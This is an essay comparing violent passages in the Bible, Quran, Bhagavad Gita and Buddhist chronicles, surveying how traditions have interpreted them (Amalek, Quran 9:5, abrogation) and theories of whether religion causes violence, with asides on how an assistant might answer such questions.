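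Other software comparisons of scriptures can be mistaken for measures of violence. *Comparative Analysis of Religious Texts* (Mahit Nandan, Godbole, Kapparad and colleagues, 2025) ran English translations of the Bible, the Quran and the Bhagavad Gita through VADER, a program designed for social media posts that scores words as positive or negative. The Gita had the highest share of positive verses, even though in it Krishna urges Arjuna to fight his own relatives. The paper warns that the scores reflect word choice, not moral content.

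### Conquest texts and war verses

Philip Jenkins, a historian of religion, compared what the texts tell people to do rather than counting words. In KPBS's *Is The Bible More Violent Than The Quran?* (2010), he says he was surprised to find the Quran "far less bloody" than the Bible. His main example is *herem*, war in which the Israelites completely destroy an enemy. In 1 Samuel 15, God orders King Saul to kill every Amalekite, including infants, along with their animals. Saul doesn't fully obey, and God takes away his kingdom. Jenkins calls this genocide. He considers the Quran's laws of war reasonably humane by seventh-century standards.

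Jenkins had already made the case in the Boston Globe, accusing some critics of Islam of hypocrisy, according to The Immanent Frame's summary in *Violence in the Bible and Qur'an* (2009). He developed it in his book *Laying Down the Sword* (2011). Comment's *Wrathful and Loving* lists the passages he considers most disturbing, including commands in Deuteronomy to wage *herem* against the Canaanites. *Lest Ye Be Judged* (Appleby, 2011) describes a table in which Jenkins grades violent texts. The worst grade, "extreme", goes to texts that call for an enemy's annihilation or for violence against particular races or ethnic groups. The Bible has many of these, and Jenkins finds nothing strictly comparable in the Quran, whose war verses give a defeated enemy more chances to make peace and survive.

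The Christian Century notes that most of the book is about the Bible and that some readers will want more on the Quran. The complaint is fair because "nothing comparable" is a claim about the whole Quran. The claim also holds only for orders given to humans, since in the Quran God himself wipes out several peoples, including the people of Lot.

Jenkins's critics reply that he is comparing commands for past wars with commands that still apply. Andrew Bostom, who edited a book on jihad, said on the same broadcast that the Bible describes the destruction of one enemy at one time, while the Quran urges a continuing struggle against unbelievers. Ibrahim makes this argument most fully in *Are Judaism and Christianity as Violent as Islam?* (2009). He contrasts God's commands to the Israelites to kill Hittites, Amorites and other named peoples with the Quran's commands to Muslims to kill idolaters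 "wherever" they find them and to fight Jews and Christians "until" they pay tribute. He concludes that biblical violence is "descriptive, not prescriptive".

Deuteronomy 20 is an order, and Ibrahim himself accepts that God gave it, so "expired" describes it better than "descriptive". Nobody can now obey an order to kill Hittites. Jenkins's table of extreme texts misses this real difference between orders that have expired and orders that can still be obeyed. But the difference is less clear than Ibrahim suggests. In Exodus 17, God promises war with Amalek from generation to generation, which doesn't sound like a single campaign. Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier of Jewish law, listed the destruction of the Canaanite nations and of Amalek among the Torah's commandments, although he added that the memory of those nations had perished. This contradicts Ibrahim's claim that the violence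 never entered Jewish law. Later readers can also apply an enemy's name to new groups. According to Jenkins, medieval popes declared Muslims to be Amalekites, and Protestants and Catholics later said the same of each other.

General wording doesn't make an order permanent either. Muslims who limit 9:5 to tribes that broke a treaty can point to the verse before it, which exempts polytheists who kept theirs. Counting violent verses won't settle whether their reading is right.

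So Jenkins has a good case that the Bible's worst orders are more severe, and Ibrahim has a reasonable one that some of the Quran's are wider in scope. Both claims can be true, but combining them into a single ranking would again require a value judgement.

### Where does a scripture end?

The Bible and the Quran can be compared as two books, but Hindu and Buddhist scriptures have less clear boundaries. The Gita, for example, has about 700 verses and ends before the fighting starts. It is part of the *Mahabharata*, an epic traditionally said to have 100,000 verses, in which the war kills nearly everyone who takes part. A count could find almost no violence in Hindu scripture or a great deal, depending on whether it covers only the Gita or the whole epic.

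Buddhist scripture is too large to code by hand, so a counter would take a sample. *SiPaKosa* (2026), a paper introducing a collection of Buddhist texts from Sri Lanka, lists a Chinese Buddhist archive with more than 5,320 works, while a Bible has about 31,000 verses. A sample might include the *Dhammapada*, a short and popular collection of sayings that condemns violence. It might also include the *Mahavamsa*, a Sri Lankan chronicle in which monks console a king after a war by telling him that only one and a half of the people he killed counted. A strict counter would omit the chronicle because it lies outside the Theravada canon, even though it has mattered a great deal to Sri Lankan Buddhists.

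Many religions also keep much of their law outside the main scripture. The Quran prescribes a hundred lashes for adultery, but the stoning penalty in classical Islamic law comes from hadith, the reports of what Muhammad said and did. The New Testament has no criminal code, but medieval canon law, the law of the Catholic Church, required bishops to hand condemned heretics to secular rulers for punishment. The *Laws of Manu*, one of the Hindu dharma texts on duty and law, prescribes cutting out the tongue of a low-caste man who insults his superiors.

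Ibrahim complains that Anderson left out the hadith, where he finds more calls to violence against unbelievers than in the Quran. The omission matters, but comparing the Quran and hadith together with the Bible alone would be just as lopsided. Researchers would also have to choose which hadith to include, since Sunni and Shia Muslims rely on different collections. *Hadith computational science in the age of large language models* (2026) lists a recent project that assembled a hadith corpus with a stated size of 1.2 million. The Quran has about 6,000 verses, so it would make up very little of a combined count.

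Later law can soften a scripture as well as add to it. *Is this Judaism?*, a journal article on Jewish ethics and the war in Gaza, describes how the Talmud and later commentaries often turned the Bible's harsh local commands into more general principles. The Mishnah, the oldest part of the Talmud, calls a court destructive if it executes one person in seven years. A tally of violent passages can't record this softening because it can only add passages. A rabbi's argument that a stoning law should never be carried out would probably count as another mention of stoning.

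Genre causes a similar problem within a single canon. An average across the Bible's chronicles, laws, poems and letters describes none of them well. *Analysis of Inter-Testamental References Reveal Five Groups of Books* (2025) used software to sort the Christian Bible into five groups by shared phrases, though the researchers chose settings that gave interpretable results. The Quran has few long battle narratives and more often addresses its audience directly. Muslims tell the story of Muhammad's wars mainly in biographies and hadith. A fairer comparison would set Joshua beside the early biographies of Muhammad, and Deuteronomy's rules of war beside the Quran's. This would produce several modest findings instead of one percentage for each religion.

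### What a count can support in an answer

Counts are most useful for checking claims that something is or isn't in a scripture. If a user insists that the Bible contains no command to massacre people, an assistant can cite 1 Samuel 15. Even a rough count would disprove the claim that the Quran is only about war.

A count can also support a ranking that stays the same under reasonable changes of method. The Old Testament contains more killing than the New Testament, both in total and as a share of the text, and many more orders to kill. A counter could narrow the gap by including threats of hell and the disasters in the Book of Revelation, but this would take deliberate effort. The ranking of the Bible and the Quran, however, reverses when the counter divides by length or changes the definition of violence, so an assistant that gives one ranking without its method is choosing which book to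 present as more violent.

If a user asks which of the two is more violent, an assistant could reply: "It depends on what you count. The Bible has more violent passages, partly because it is much longer, and it includes orders to wipe out whole peoples, which the Quran doesn't. If you include threats of hell, the Quran may have the larger share. Some of its orders to fight are also worded more generally, and Muslims disagree about whether they still apply." The reply omits Anderson's 5.3% and 2.1%. If the user asks for figures, the assistant should give them and say who produced them and what they measure.

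## Who settles what a violent passage means?

Muslims disagree about whether verse 9:5 of the Quran still applies, and rabbis argued over whether Jews had to kill every descendant of Amalek. In each dispute, all sides read the same words. Hermeneutics is the study of how people interpret texts, and much of it grew out of disputes about scripture and law.

### Four places to look for a meaning

Legal philosophers often discuss whether a sign reading "No vehicles in the park" bans bicycles. One person might look to the author's intention and ask what the council members had in mind when they passed the rule. Another might look to the original setting and find that motorcyclists had been racing there. A third might go by the wording and point out that the dictionary counts a bicycle as a vehicle. A fourth might go by the community of readers, here the wardens, who have let cyclists through for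 thirty years. These people can disagree even if none of them has misread the sign.

People disagree about who the author of a scripture was. A Muslim who asks about the intent behind Quran 9:5 is asking about God, while a secular historian is asking about people in seventh-century Arabia. The evidence for the original setting often comes from reports that believers wrote down generations later. Communities of readers have also split, sometimes over these passages.

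The American critic E. D. Hirsch argued that the author's intention has to come first, because otherwise nobody could be wrong about a text. He called what later readers make of a text its "significance", which can change while the meaning stays the same. The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer didn't think anyone could separate meaning from significance so neatly. Every reader starts with expectations, many of them from a tradition that the text helped to form. A judge, for example, works out what a statute means partly by deciding how it applies to the case in hand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans-Georg Gadamer*, he rejected both subjectivism and relativism, so his view doesn't imply that readers can simply make meanings up. He thought a good reader is prepared to find that their expectations were wrong.

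Wilfred Cantwell Smith, a Canadian historian of religion, put more weight on the readers. He wrote in *What Is Scripture?* (1993) that any verse of any scripture means what it has meant "to those for whom it has been meaningful". One of his examples is the Song of Songs, a collection of erotic poems in the Bible. As HuffPost recounts, Jewish sages reinterpreted the poems as words of love between God and Israel, and medieval Christians as the joyful union of humanity with God. A historian who described the book only as love poetry would leave out most of what it has meant to readers for two thousand years.

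In *The Idea of an Anthropology of Islam*, the anthropologist Talal Asad (1986) rejected the idea that Islam is whatever Muslims say it is, because everywhere there are Muslims who say that what other people take to be Islam isn't Islam. He proposed treating Islam as a "discursive tradition", roughly a long argument, anchored in the Quran and the hadith, in which people teach one another the correct way to do things and give reasons. Some of them have the power to require one practice and suppress another. Asad calls this relationship between power and truth "orthodoxy". A court, a seminary or a government can therefore settle what a verse means for the people under its authority, until someone else gains that authority.

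Many believers would reject all of this. A writer in Renovatio, the journal of a Muslim college in California, objects that neither Asad nor other leading academics describe Islam in a way that most Muslims in history would accept. Believers who think God fixed the meaning of a verse think a court can interpret it rightly or wrongly but can't change it.

### The Canaanites and Amalek

In Deuteronomy 20, God orders the Israelites to leave nothing that breathes alive in the cities of Canaan. Deuteronomy 25 orders them to blot out the memory of Amalek, a people who had attacked the stragglers as Israel left Egypt. An essay from Yeshivat Har Etzion (2023), an Israeli religious academy, points out that this second order comes between "Remember" and "Do not forget" and doesn't literally mention killing. But 1 Samuel 15 explicitly orders the killing of Amalekites, including infants. In *The Ethics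 of the Case of Amalek*, Kimelman (2014) asks what difference it makes which of these books a reader starts with.

The rabbis of the Talmud were already uneasy about the killing of the Amalekites. *The Punishment of Amalek in Jewish Tradition* (Sagi, 1994) discusses a passage in which King Saul argues with God. Saul asks how so many people can be killed when the Torah requires a solemn ritual if even one person is found murdered. He also asks what the children have done, if the adults sinned. A voice from heaven tells him not to be too righteous, but Sagi observes that this doesn't answer him.

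Later rabbis did better with **legal narrowing**, which leaves a law in force but adds conditions, about whom it covers or what must happen first, until few or no cases meet them. One such condition was that a person be identifiable as a member of the nation the law named. In the Mishnah, a convert from Ammon asks to join Israel, though the Torah bars Ammonites. Rabbi Joshua lets him in because the Assyrian king Sennacherib had long ago mixed up all the nations, and nobody could say any longer who was an Ammonite. Several nineteenth-century rabbis applied the same reasoning to the commandment to destroy Amalek. They held that it remained in force but that nobody could now carry it out.

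In the twelfth century, Maimonides ruled that Israel must offer peace even to Amalek, and may kill the Amalekites only if they refuse. To have peace, they had to accept seven basic laws that Jewish tradition applies to all humanity, pay tribute and submit to servitude. The offer made the war depend on their conduct instead of their ancestry. According to Sagi, no earlier rabbinic source had extended such an offer to Amalek, and a contemporary, Abraham of Posquières, called the ruling a distortion. Avraham Bornstein, a rabbi who died in 1910, defended it by citing a biblical verse that forbids putting children to death for what their fathers did.

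Origen of Alexandria, a third-century Christian teacher, read the Canaanites as **allegory**. Magree (2023) explains in *The Nonviolent Christ at the Apocalyptic Center of Origen's Homilies on Joshua* that Origen worked in three steps. He first used the passages he found clearest to work out the point of scripture as a whole, which he took to be salvation through Christ. He then looked for places where the literal sense was absurd or unworthy of God. For instance, Joshua leaves the city of Ai uninhabitable forever, and Origen doubted that this could be true of a piece of land. Finally, he gave the people and places new meanings. Joshua and Jesus have the same name in Greek, so the commander stands for Christ. The Canaanites stand for the reader's own vices, and the order to leave nothing breathing means getting rid of every trace of anger.

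Origen thought the alternatives were worse. If Christians took such commands literally, he wrote, "it will be necessary for us to shed blood incessantly". Marcion, a Christian of the previous century, had concluded that a god this violent couldn't be the father of Jesus, and rejected the Old Testament. Origen wanted to keep it without obeying its violent commands literally. *We Slay Demons*, a study of his views, argues that he opposed military service because it got in the way of Christians' moral progress, but never rejected all warfare.

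Allegory can also make a passage more dangerous. Teachers in Hasidism, a Jewish revival movement that began in the eighteenth century, often read Amalek as the evil impulse inside each person, which gives nobody a reason to hurt anyone. But other Jewish writers read Amalek as a force of evil that keeps taking new human forms. Sagi cites a rabbi who held that anyone who hates the people of Israel as such belongs to Amalek's race. Many religious Jews understood the Nazis this way. Once the name no longer depends on ancestry, a reader can attach it to any enemy, and the conditions that rabbis had built into the law don't carry over.

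In 1980 Israel Hess, a campus rabbi at an Israeli university, published an article whose title called genocide a commandment of the Torah, and he applied that commandment to Israel's present enemies. The Jewish Journal's *Amalek and the Problem of Human Cruelty* says that radical Jews who attack Palestinian civilians justify the attacks with the word "Amalek". After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told Israelis to remember what Amalek had done to them. South Africa quoted this at the International Court of Justice as evidence of genocidal intent, and Netanyahu's office replied that he had been describing Hamas. Each side could cite a long history of Jews using the name in the way it claimed.

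Some rabbis defend the command to destroy Amalek as it stands. Yeshivat Har Bracha's *Annihilating Amalek is Different than Nazi Actions* calls it measure-for-measure retribution for what the Amalekites did to the towns they looted. Someone can accept that defense without believing that anyone alive today is an Amalekite. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Mitzva Destroy Amalek and Our Moral Qualms* says that the commandment looks like genocide and causes discomfort, and that it doesn't apply today because the nation is gone.

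### Verse 9:5 beside 2:190 and 2:256

In Quran 9:5, God tells the Muslims to kill the idolaters wherever they find them once the sacred months are over, and to capture, besiege and ambush them. If the idolaters repent, pray and give alms, the Muslims must let them go. People who quote the verse often stop before that sentence, and they seldom go on to 9:6, which orders Muslims to give asylum to any idolater who asks for it. Verse 2:190 tells Muslims to fight those who fight them and not to transgress, and 2:256 says there is no compulsion in religion.

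Jurists who thought these verses conflicted could turn to **abrogation**. When two verses give incompatible rulings on the same matter, the jurist establishes which came later and treats that one as the law. Muslims still recite the earlier verse but no longer act on it. Abrogation applies to commands, not beliefs. In the usual example, Muslims prayed facing Jerusalem until a new revelation told them to face Mecca. Chapter 9 is one of the latest in the Quran, so a jurist who sees a conflict between 9:5 and 2:190 will usually decide in favor of 9:5.

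Almuslih's *The Verse of the Sword and the Jurisprudence of Violence 2* (2022) describes the Salafi-jihadi reading of Quran 9:5, in which a man's unbelief is reason enough to kill him, even if he isn't a combatant. Supporters of this reading cite the many jurists and commentators who held that 9:5 had abrogated every verse that ran counter to it. Ibn Salama, an eleventh-century scholar, put the number of abrogated verses at about 124, according to Raymond Ibrahim's *Islamic Jihad and the Doctrine of Abrogation* in The Christian Post.

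But the scholars who used abrogation never agreed on which verses had been cancelled. About five centuries after Ibn Salama, the Egyptian scholar al-Suyuti accepted only 21 abrogated verses in the Quran, as WikiIslam's *List of Abrogations in the Qur'an* records, and a few people held that there were none. The fourteenth-century commentator Ibn Kathir reports that some early authorities thought verse 47:4, which lets Muslims free or ransom prisoners, had cancelled 9:5. Others thought 9:5 had cancelled 47:4. Al-Tabari, writing around 900, concluded that 2:190 was still in force and that its ban on transgressing protected women and children.

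The main way to restrict a violent verse is **contextual limitation**. The reader finds out what prompted the verse and whom it was about, then applies its order only to those people or to others in the same position. Muslim scholars collected reports of such "occasions of revelation". One report about Qur'an 2:256 concerns families in Medina whose children had grown up among a Jewish tribe. When the Muslims expelled the tribe, the parents wanted to force the children to convert, and the verse forbade it. The occasion usually given for 9:5 is that Arab tribes had broken treaties. But classical jurists had a maxim that a ruling follows the general wording of a verse, not the particular event behind it, so knowing the occasion doesn't automatically limit whom the verse applies to.

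The twentieth-century Pakistani scholar Fazlur Rahman developed contextual limitation into a "double movement", which Andini applies to 9:5 in *Dari Penafsiran Yang Keras Ke Lembut*. The reader goes back to the original situation to find the moral purpose of the ruling, then returns to the present to ask what would serve that purpose now. It is hard to decide how to state the purpose. The verse resembles a modern rule of self-defence if it was meant to protect a community from people who break treaties, but not if it was meant to rid Arabia of idolatry. Readers cannot tell from the history which description to use.

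Muslim thinkers of the last century divided along these lines. Rashid Rida, a reformer who died in 1935, read every verse in its own context and allowed only defensive war. Sayyid Qutb, an Egyptian Islamist whom the government hanged in 1966, treated some verses on fighting as temporary and others, including 9:5, as final. Osama bin Laden went further than both Rida and the medieval jurists. The jurists often permitted wars of expansion, but they required a legitimate ruler to declare them and generally forbade killing women and children. Joel Hayward, a scholar of warfare, calls the view of bin Laden and his deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri an extreme minority opinion within Islam.

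Academic historians disagree too. Reuven Firestone, as WikiIslamica's *Jihad in Islamic Law* summarises him, found no consistent tradition in the commentaries on how to read the fighting verses. It was the legal writers who arranged them into stages, from defence to attack. Firestone himself thinks that the verses are inconsistent because they reflect different factions among the first Muslims. If he is right, then the original setting doesn't contain a single intention for anybody to recover. (Muslims who believe that God is the author can't easily accept this.)

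Asma Afsaruddin compared commentators from the tenth through fourteenth centuries. According to Sadek Hamid's 2015 review of her book *Striving in the Path of God* (2013), she concludes that the idea of jihad as mainly armed combat is relatively late and contested, and that the Quran's uses of the word include patience and peaceful effort. But David Cook thinks it "bathetic and laughable" to define jihad as the effort to lead a good life. In a passage quoted in The New York Sun's *Jihad Through History*, he argues that the word has primarily meant "warfare with spiritual significance" throughout history.

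Afsaruddin and Cook disagree less than it seems about the meaning of "jihad". Afsaruddin gives priority to the Quran's wording and its early readers, and Cook to what Muslims have mostly meant by the word since. These views can be compatible because a word can start out broad and narrow later. The two still disagree about how much the early evidence shows and how much weight the law books deserve. Afsaruddin's *Jihad and Martyrdom in Islamic Thought and History* argues that academics rely on those books too heavily.

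### Krishna's advice and a king's remorse

In the Bhagavad Gita, the warrior Arjuna puts down his bow when he sees relatives and teachers in the opposing army. He picks it up again after Krishna tells him that the soul can't be killed, that fighting is a warrior's duty, and that he should act without wanting the results.

Gandhi read the Gita's battlefield as the human heart and the two armies as its better and worse impulses, a method close to Origen's. He admitted that one could say the Gita, read literally, allows a person to fight a war without attachment to its results. But he wrote that forty years of trying to live by the book had convinced him that nobody could reach perfect detachment without nonviolence. He considered this experience the best evidence there was, because he thought people understood the Gita by practising it, though a reader who looks only at the wording will find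 it weak.

The nationalist leader Bal Gangadhar Tilak took the fighting in the Gita literally. In a speech in 1897 he defended a seventeenth-century Hindu king who had killed a Muslim general, and said that Krishna permits a man to kill even his teachers and kinsmen if he isn't acting for his own gain. Ten days later assassins shot two British officials in Pune, and a court jailed Tilak for sedition. Nathuram Godse, who murdered Gandhi in 1948, told the court that anyone who called Krishna and Arjuna guilty of violence didn't understand human action. He reportedly carried a copy of the Gita to the gallows.

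Tilak stayed closer to the wording than Gandhi did, but he also had to add to it. Krishna is speaking to one man, a warrior by birth, on the field of a declared war. To apply Krishna's words to an assassin in Pune, a reader has to decide that Arjuna stands for anyone with a just cause.

The Buddhist case comes from the *Mahavamsa*, a Sri Lankan chronicle. King Dutthagamani has defeated the Tamil king Elara but can't enjoy his victory because he keeps thinking of the dead. Monks tell him that he has killed only one and a half people. They count one man as half a person because he had taken refuge in the Buddha, his teaching and his monks, and another as a whole person because he had also taken on the five moral precepts. They say the rest were unbelievers and no more important than animals.

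On 30 October 2017, the senior monk Sitagu Sayadaw told this story to army officers while Myanmar's army was driving the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people, out of the country. He added that the monks of Sri Lanka had said it, not him. Sinhalese nationalists in Sri Lanka have long treated Dutthagamani as a model defender of Buddhism.

Buddhists who reject the monks' advice can say that the monks were wrong, rather than look for a gentler meaning in their advice. The chronicle is about a thousand years younger than the Buddha and isn't part of the canon. In the canon, the Buddha tells a professional soldier that a man who dies in battle trying to kill others goes to hell. Other readers point to the king's grief, which the anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere attributed to a Buddhist conscience, or to the chronicle's respect for Elara as a just ruler. Ranking one text above another is a simple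 way to deny a passage authority, but Jews can't do this with Deuteronomy, or Muslims with Quran 9:5.

### Do texts mean whatever readers bring to them?

Readers have interpreted violent passages in very different ways, but this doesn't prove that the wording has no effect on interpretation. Origen read a massacre as an exercise in self-control. Gandhi read the battle in the Bhagavad Gita as an argument for nonviolence, while Tilak used the same book to defend a killing. If a text could support any reading, the reader's politics or temperament would have to explain the interpretation, and there would be no point in asking an assistant what the text means.

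Politics explains a lot about how people read violent passages. Reconstructing Judaism's *Confronting the Legacy of Amalek* argues that the rabbis toned down violent texts because they had seen what Rome did to the Jews after failed revolts. But a political motive isn't enough to justify a reading, and people inside these traditions don't behave as though any reading will do. When Abraham of Posquières called Maimonides's ruling a distortion, he assumed there was a meaning to distort. Moshe Amiel, a twentieth-century rabbi, thought Jews should blot out what Amalek stood for and not a people, and he based this on a Talmudic passage about wanting sins, not sinners, to disappear.

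A determined reader can find almost any meaning in almost any text, but some readings need many more extra assumptions than others, and other believers can challenge each assumption. Origen needed a theory of scripture and a pun on Joshua's name to get a peaceful lesson from the Book of Joshua, whereas in the *Dhammapada* the Buddha says directly that everyone fears death and that nobody should kill. Even Smith's formula is less permissive than it sounds, because what a verse *has meant* to a community is a matter of history. Someone who claims that Christians have always read Joshua as Origen did, for example, is mistaken.

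### Is the plain sense fixed, and are moderates avoiding it?

Critics such as Spencer (2015), in *The Most Important Sura*, make the opposite claim. They say that verse 9:5 is an order to kill and that Muslims who limit it to seventh-century Arabia are embarrassed by their own book. Their best evidence comes from Muslim scholars. Spencer quotes Ibn Kathir, who took "wherever you find them" to mean anywhere on earth except the sacred area in Mecca. Christ Over All's *Are Islamic Terrorists Misreading the Quran?* cites al-Hasan al-Basri, a revered early scholar, as holding that the verse remains valid until the Day of Judgment. Critics can use Gandhi and Origen in the same way, since both admitted that the literal sense of the text went against their readings.

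People other than terrorists have read Quran 9:5 as a general order, and jihad has sometimes meant warfare. Both facts are often denied, and an assistant that repeats those denials to be kind to Muslims is giving false information.

But the critics' reading needs interpretation too. Verse 9:5 doesn't say that it cancels 2:190, or that "the idolaters" includes everyone who will ever worship an idol. The verses on either side of it make exceptions for idolaters who keep treaties or ask for asylum. To get a permanent order to attack unbelievers, a reader has to add the doctrine of abrogation and put the verse's general wording above the occasion of its revelation. Critics can reply that many classical jurists did exactly that, but then their argument rests on what a community of readers decided rather than on the plain sense, and it is hard to see why later readers couldn't also settle the meaning.

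Restrictive readings also predate the modern era. Origen was preaching on Joshua around the year 250, the ruling on the Ammonite convert is older than that, and al-Tabari's defence of 2:190 is over a thousand years old. Some limits are recent, such as Fazlur Rahman's method, and moderates who present those as what Muslims always believed misrepresent the history. On the charge of evasion, moderates do have a motive to find a peaceful meaning, but militants looking for recruits and polemicists looking for an indictment have motives too, so motives don't help to decide between their readings.

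### What an assistant can state flatly

An assistant can say without hedging that Quran 9:5 contains an order to kill idolaters and to stop if they repent, and that Krishna urges Arjuna to fight. It can explain how each passage has been read, by whom and when, how common each reading is, and what interpretive steps it requires. It can correct a user who claims that no Muslim jurist ever applied 9:5 beyond Arabia, or that all of them did. It can also report historians' views of what the first audience probably understood, presenting them as historical conclusions with the confidence the evidence supports.

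An AI assistant shouldn't say which reading of a violent passage is the true one without knowing whether the author was God or a human being, and whether meaning depends on the author, the wording or the religious community. It also shouldn't assume, as a secular user might, that the passage means whatever its human author had in mind. That would take for granted both atheism and E. D. Hirsch's theory that a text means what its author intended. Saying that bin Laden misunderstood Islam, or that he understood it correctly, also requires choosing a true reading. An assistant can say instead that he ignored limits on killing civilians that most Muslim jurists had accepted for centuries, which a user can check.

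## Does religion make people violent?

Osama bin Laden quoted Quran 9:5 in his 1996 declaration of jihad against the United States. The verse may have moved him, or he may only have expected it to move others. Many other militants also quote scripture. Koopmans, Kanol and Stolle (2020), in *Scriptural legitimation and the mobilisation of support for religious violence*, mention a collection of 2,000 texts by Islamic extremists, about three quarters of which refer to scripture that condones or prescribes violence. Recruiters evidently think such passages persuade people. Researchers can study whether the passages have that effect without deciding what they really mean.

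Almost everybody accepts that religious beliefs and practices sometimes make violence more likely. Scholars mostly argue about whether religion does this more than secular commitments such as nationalism and communism.

### What might religion add?

People often fight over scarce things, such as land and water. The biblical scholar Hector Avalos argues that religion creates more of them, which gives believers more to fight over. A scripture gives only some people access to God's will, a shrine makes one piece of ground holier than the rest, and a religion may reserve God's favour or salvation for its own members. Avalos adds a moral premise that nobody can check whether a hill is holy, as they can check whether water exists, so a person who kills for the hill takes a real life for a holiness that may not exist. He concludes that religions are "inherently prone to violence".

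In *Empirical perspectives on religion and violence*, a review of psychological research, Wright and Khoo (2019) reply that little of this is special to religion. They argue that a fight over a shrine is a fight over territory, and that secular groups favor their own members too. They seem right about the mechanism. But people might not fight over a hill if nobody thought it was holy, so religion can still explain why they are fighting over this one. The word "inherently" is harder to defend, because salvation is scarce only where a religion limits it.

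Regina Schwartz, a literary scholar, finds a similar scarcity in the Bible's monotheism. In Genesis, God accepts Abel's offering and rejects Cain's without giving a reason, and Cain kills his brother. Schwartz reads this as part of a pattern in which the one God has one blessing to give, and a people that defines itself by loyalty to him needs outsiders to define itself against. She also finds a God of plenty in the Bible, who sends the Israelites enough food for everyone in the desert, so she doesn't think the tradition has to follow that pattern.

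The Egyptologist Jan Assmann argues that ancient peoples commonly treated foreign gods as their own gods under other names, and that two kings could swear to a treaty by the gods of both sides. In his account, this stopped working once the followers of one God declared all other gods false. Assmann calls this division between true and false religion the "Mosaic distinction", after Moses. He later stressed that he was describing a possibility in the language of certain texts, and that monotheism doesn't have to lead to killing. In some of the stories he has in mind, the victims are insiders, as when the Levites kill about three thousand fellow Israelites after the people worship a golden calf.

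Neither account explains the violence of people who aren't monotheists. Assyrian kings fought in the name of their god Ashur while recognising many others. The monks who excused a king's killings in the *Mahavamsa* didn't worship a jealous God. Assmann could answer that he was explaining hostility to false belief, not war in general.

The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed militants from several religions and found that many saw their local struggle as part of a "cosmic war" between good and evil. People who think this way can't easily compromise, and they don't have to accept defeat because they believe God's side will win, even if it takes centuries. Juergensmeyer thought people were most likely to think this way when they felt their identity was under attack and they couldn't win by ordinary means. In his account, religion often makes it harder to end quarrels that it didn't start.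 This claim is narrower than Avalos's and easier to test.

### Can anyone separate religious violence from secular violence?

The theologian William Cavanaugh thinks that all such comparisons have the same flaw. His argument in *The Myth of Religious Violence* (2009) goes roughly like this:

1. To claim that religion is more prone to violence than secular ideologies, a person must be able to tell the two apart.
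2. A definition based on belief in gods leaves out Confucianism and some forms of Buddhism, which most people call religions.
3. A definition based on what religion does, such as demanding absolute loyalty, lets in nationalism and Marxism.
4. So the comparison either draws an arbitrary line or has nothing left to compare.

Cavanaugh adds that the distinction between religious and secular is a modern Western invention that makes the violence of secular states look reasonable. *The Myth of Religion as the Cause of Most Wars* (Holt, 2023) gives several of Cavanaugh's examples. Charles Kimball, a scholar of religion, lists blind obedience among the signs that a religion is turning evil, but Cavanaugh points out that the US military doesn't let its soldiers refuse to fight in a particular war. Juergensmeyer associates religious violence with absolute moral claims, and Cavanaugh replies that the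 United States first called its war in Afghanistan Operation Infinite Justice.

The historian Scott Appleby, one of the nine scholars whom Cavanaugh criticises, maintains in *Religious Violence* (2012) that there is such a thing as religion and that in some circumstances it incites or legitimates killing. A category can also be useful without a precise boundary. Police can compare burglaries at noon with burglaries at midnight even though nobody can say exactly when evening becomes night. Researchers could likewise compare clear cases and set the doubtful ones aside. Cavanaugh would probably answer that nationalism is one of the doubtful cases, and that excluding it would leave out much of the secular violence in modern history.

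A better reply is to drop the word "religion" and name specific beliefs. Researchers can ask whether people who believe that God rewards martyrs are more willing to kill, regardless of whether that belief is called religious. Cavanaugh does not object to this kind of question, because he accepts that Christianity and Islam can inspire violence. His argument therefore does not support the claim that the Crusades had nothing to do with Christianity. It also works against those who defend religion by saying that secular ideologies have killed more people, because that defense also relies on separating the religious from the secular.

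Appleby's own view, set out in *The Ambivalence of the Sacred* (2000), lies between these positions. He thinks an encounter with something a person holds sacred is powerful but has no fixed moral direction. It can lead one believer to plant a bomb and another to risk her life by standing between two armed groups. The outcome depends partly on religious leaders and on how well believers know the rest of their tradition. Unlike the popular view that Dirk Ansorge criticised, Appleby's view allows that some religious ideas lead to violence more easily than others.

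### A violent passage and a loud noise

Experiments can test parts of this dispute because researchers decide who reads what. In *When God Sanctions Killing* (2007), the psychologist Brad Bushman and his colleagues gave students the story of the mob rape and murder from the end of the Book of Judges. In the story, the other tribes of Israel take revenge on the attackers' tribe, and tens of thousands die on both sides.

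The researchers varied two things. They told half of the students that the story came from the Bible and the other half that archaeologists had found it on an ancient scroll. Half of each group also read extra lines in which God commands the Israelites to take up arms. (The lines were invented, but in the Bible's own account God also sends the Israelites into battle.)

Each student then played a game against an opponent who didn't exist. Whoever pressed a button faster could blast the other player with noise through headphones. *Christians and Torture* (2009), a teacher's blog post about the experiment, explains that the volume dial went from 0 (silence) to 10 (105 decibels, about as loud as a smoke alarm). The researchers measured aggression by how often a student chose 9 or 10.

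The first study took place at Brigham Young University, a Mormon institution, where 99% of the participating students believed in God and the Bible. They chose the loudest blasts more often if they thought the story was biblical, and also if they had read that God commanded the attack. The second study was at a university in Amsterdam, where half of the students believed in God and 27% in the Bible. The Association for Psychological Science's *When God Sanctions Killing, the People Listen* reports that the story's source mattered less there, but that God's command again led to louder blasts. This effect was larger among believers but also appeared among people who didn't believe in God.

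*Study Finds that Scripture Inspires Aggression in Students* (2007) gives sample sizes of 248 and 242. With about 124 people in each group, a difference had to be at least roughly a quarter of a standard deviation to be statistically significant. At that size, a random student from the "Bible" group would be more aggressive than a random student from the "scroll" group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. This is a modest difference, though the true figure could be higher or lower.

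A more important gap in the experiment is that nobody read a version in which a king or an elected assembly ordered the revenge. Wright and Khoo point out that people are generally more willing to do harm when an authority, religious or secular, approves of it. If a king's order had produced equally loud blasts, the experiment would be evidence about obedience, not religion. In Amsterdam, non-believers also responded to God's command, which fits that possibility quite well.

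The noise task also has problems. Elson et al. (2014) reanalysed data from three studies that had used this kind of task, applying the different methods that researchers had published. The size and statistical significance of the effects varied greatly with the method. Counting the loudest two settings and averaging all of the settings are both reasonable methods, so a finding that depends on one of them is fragile. Choosing a loud noise in a game, against an opponent who can do the same, is also very different from killing someone.

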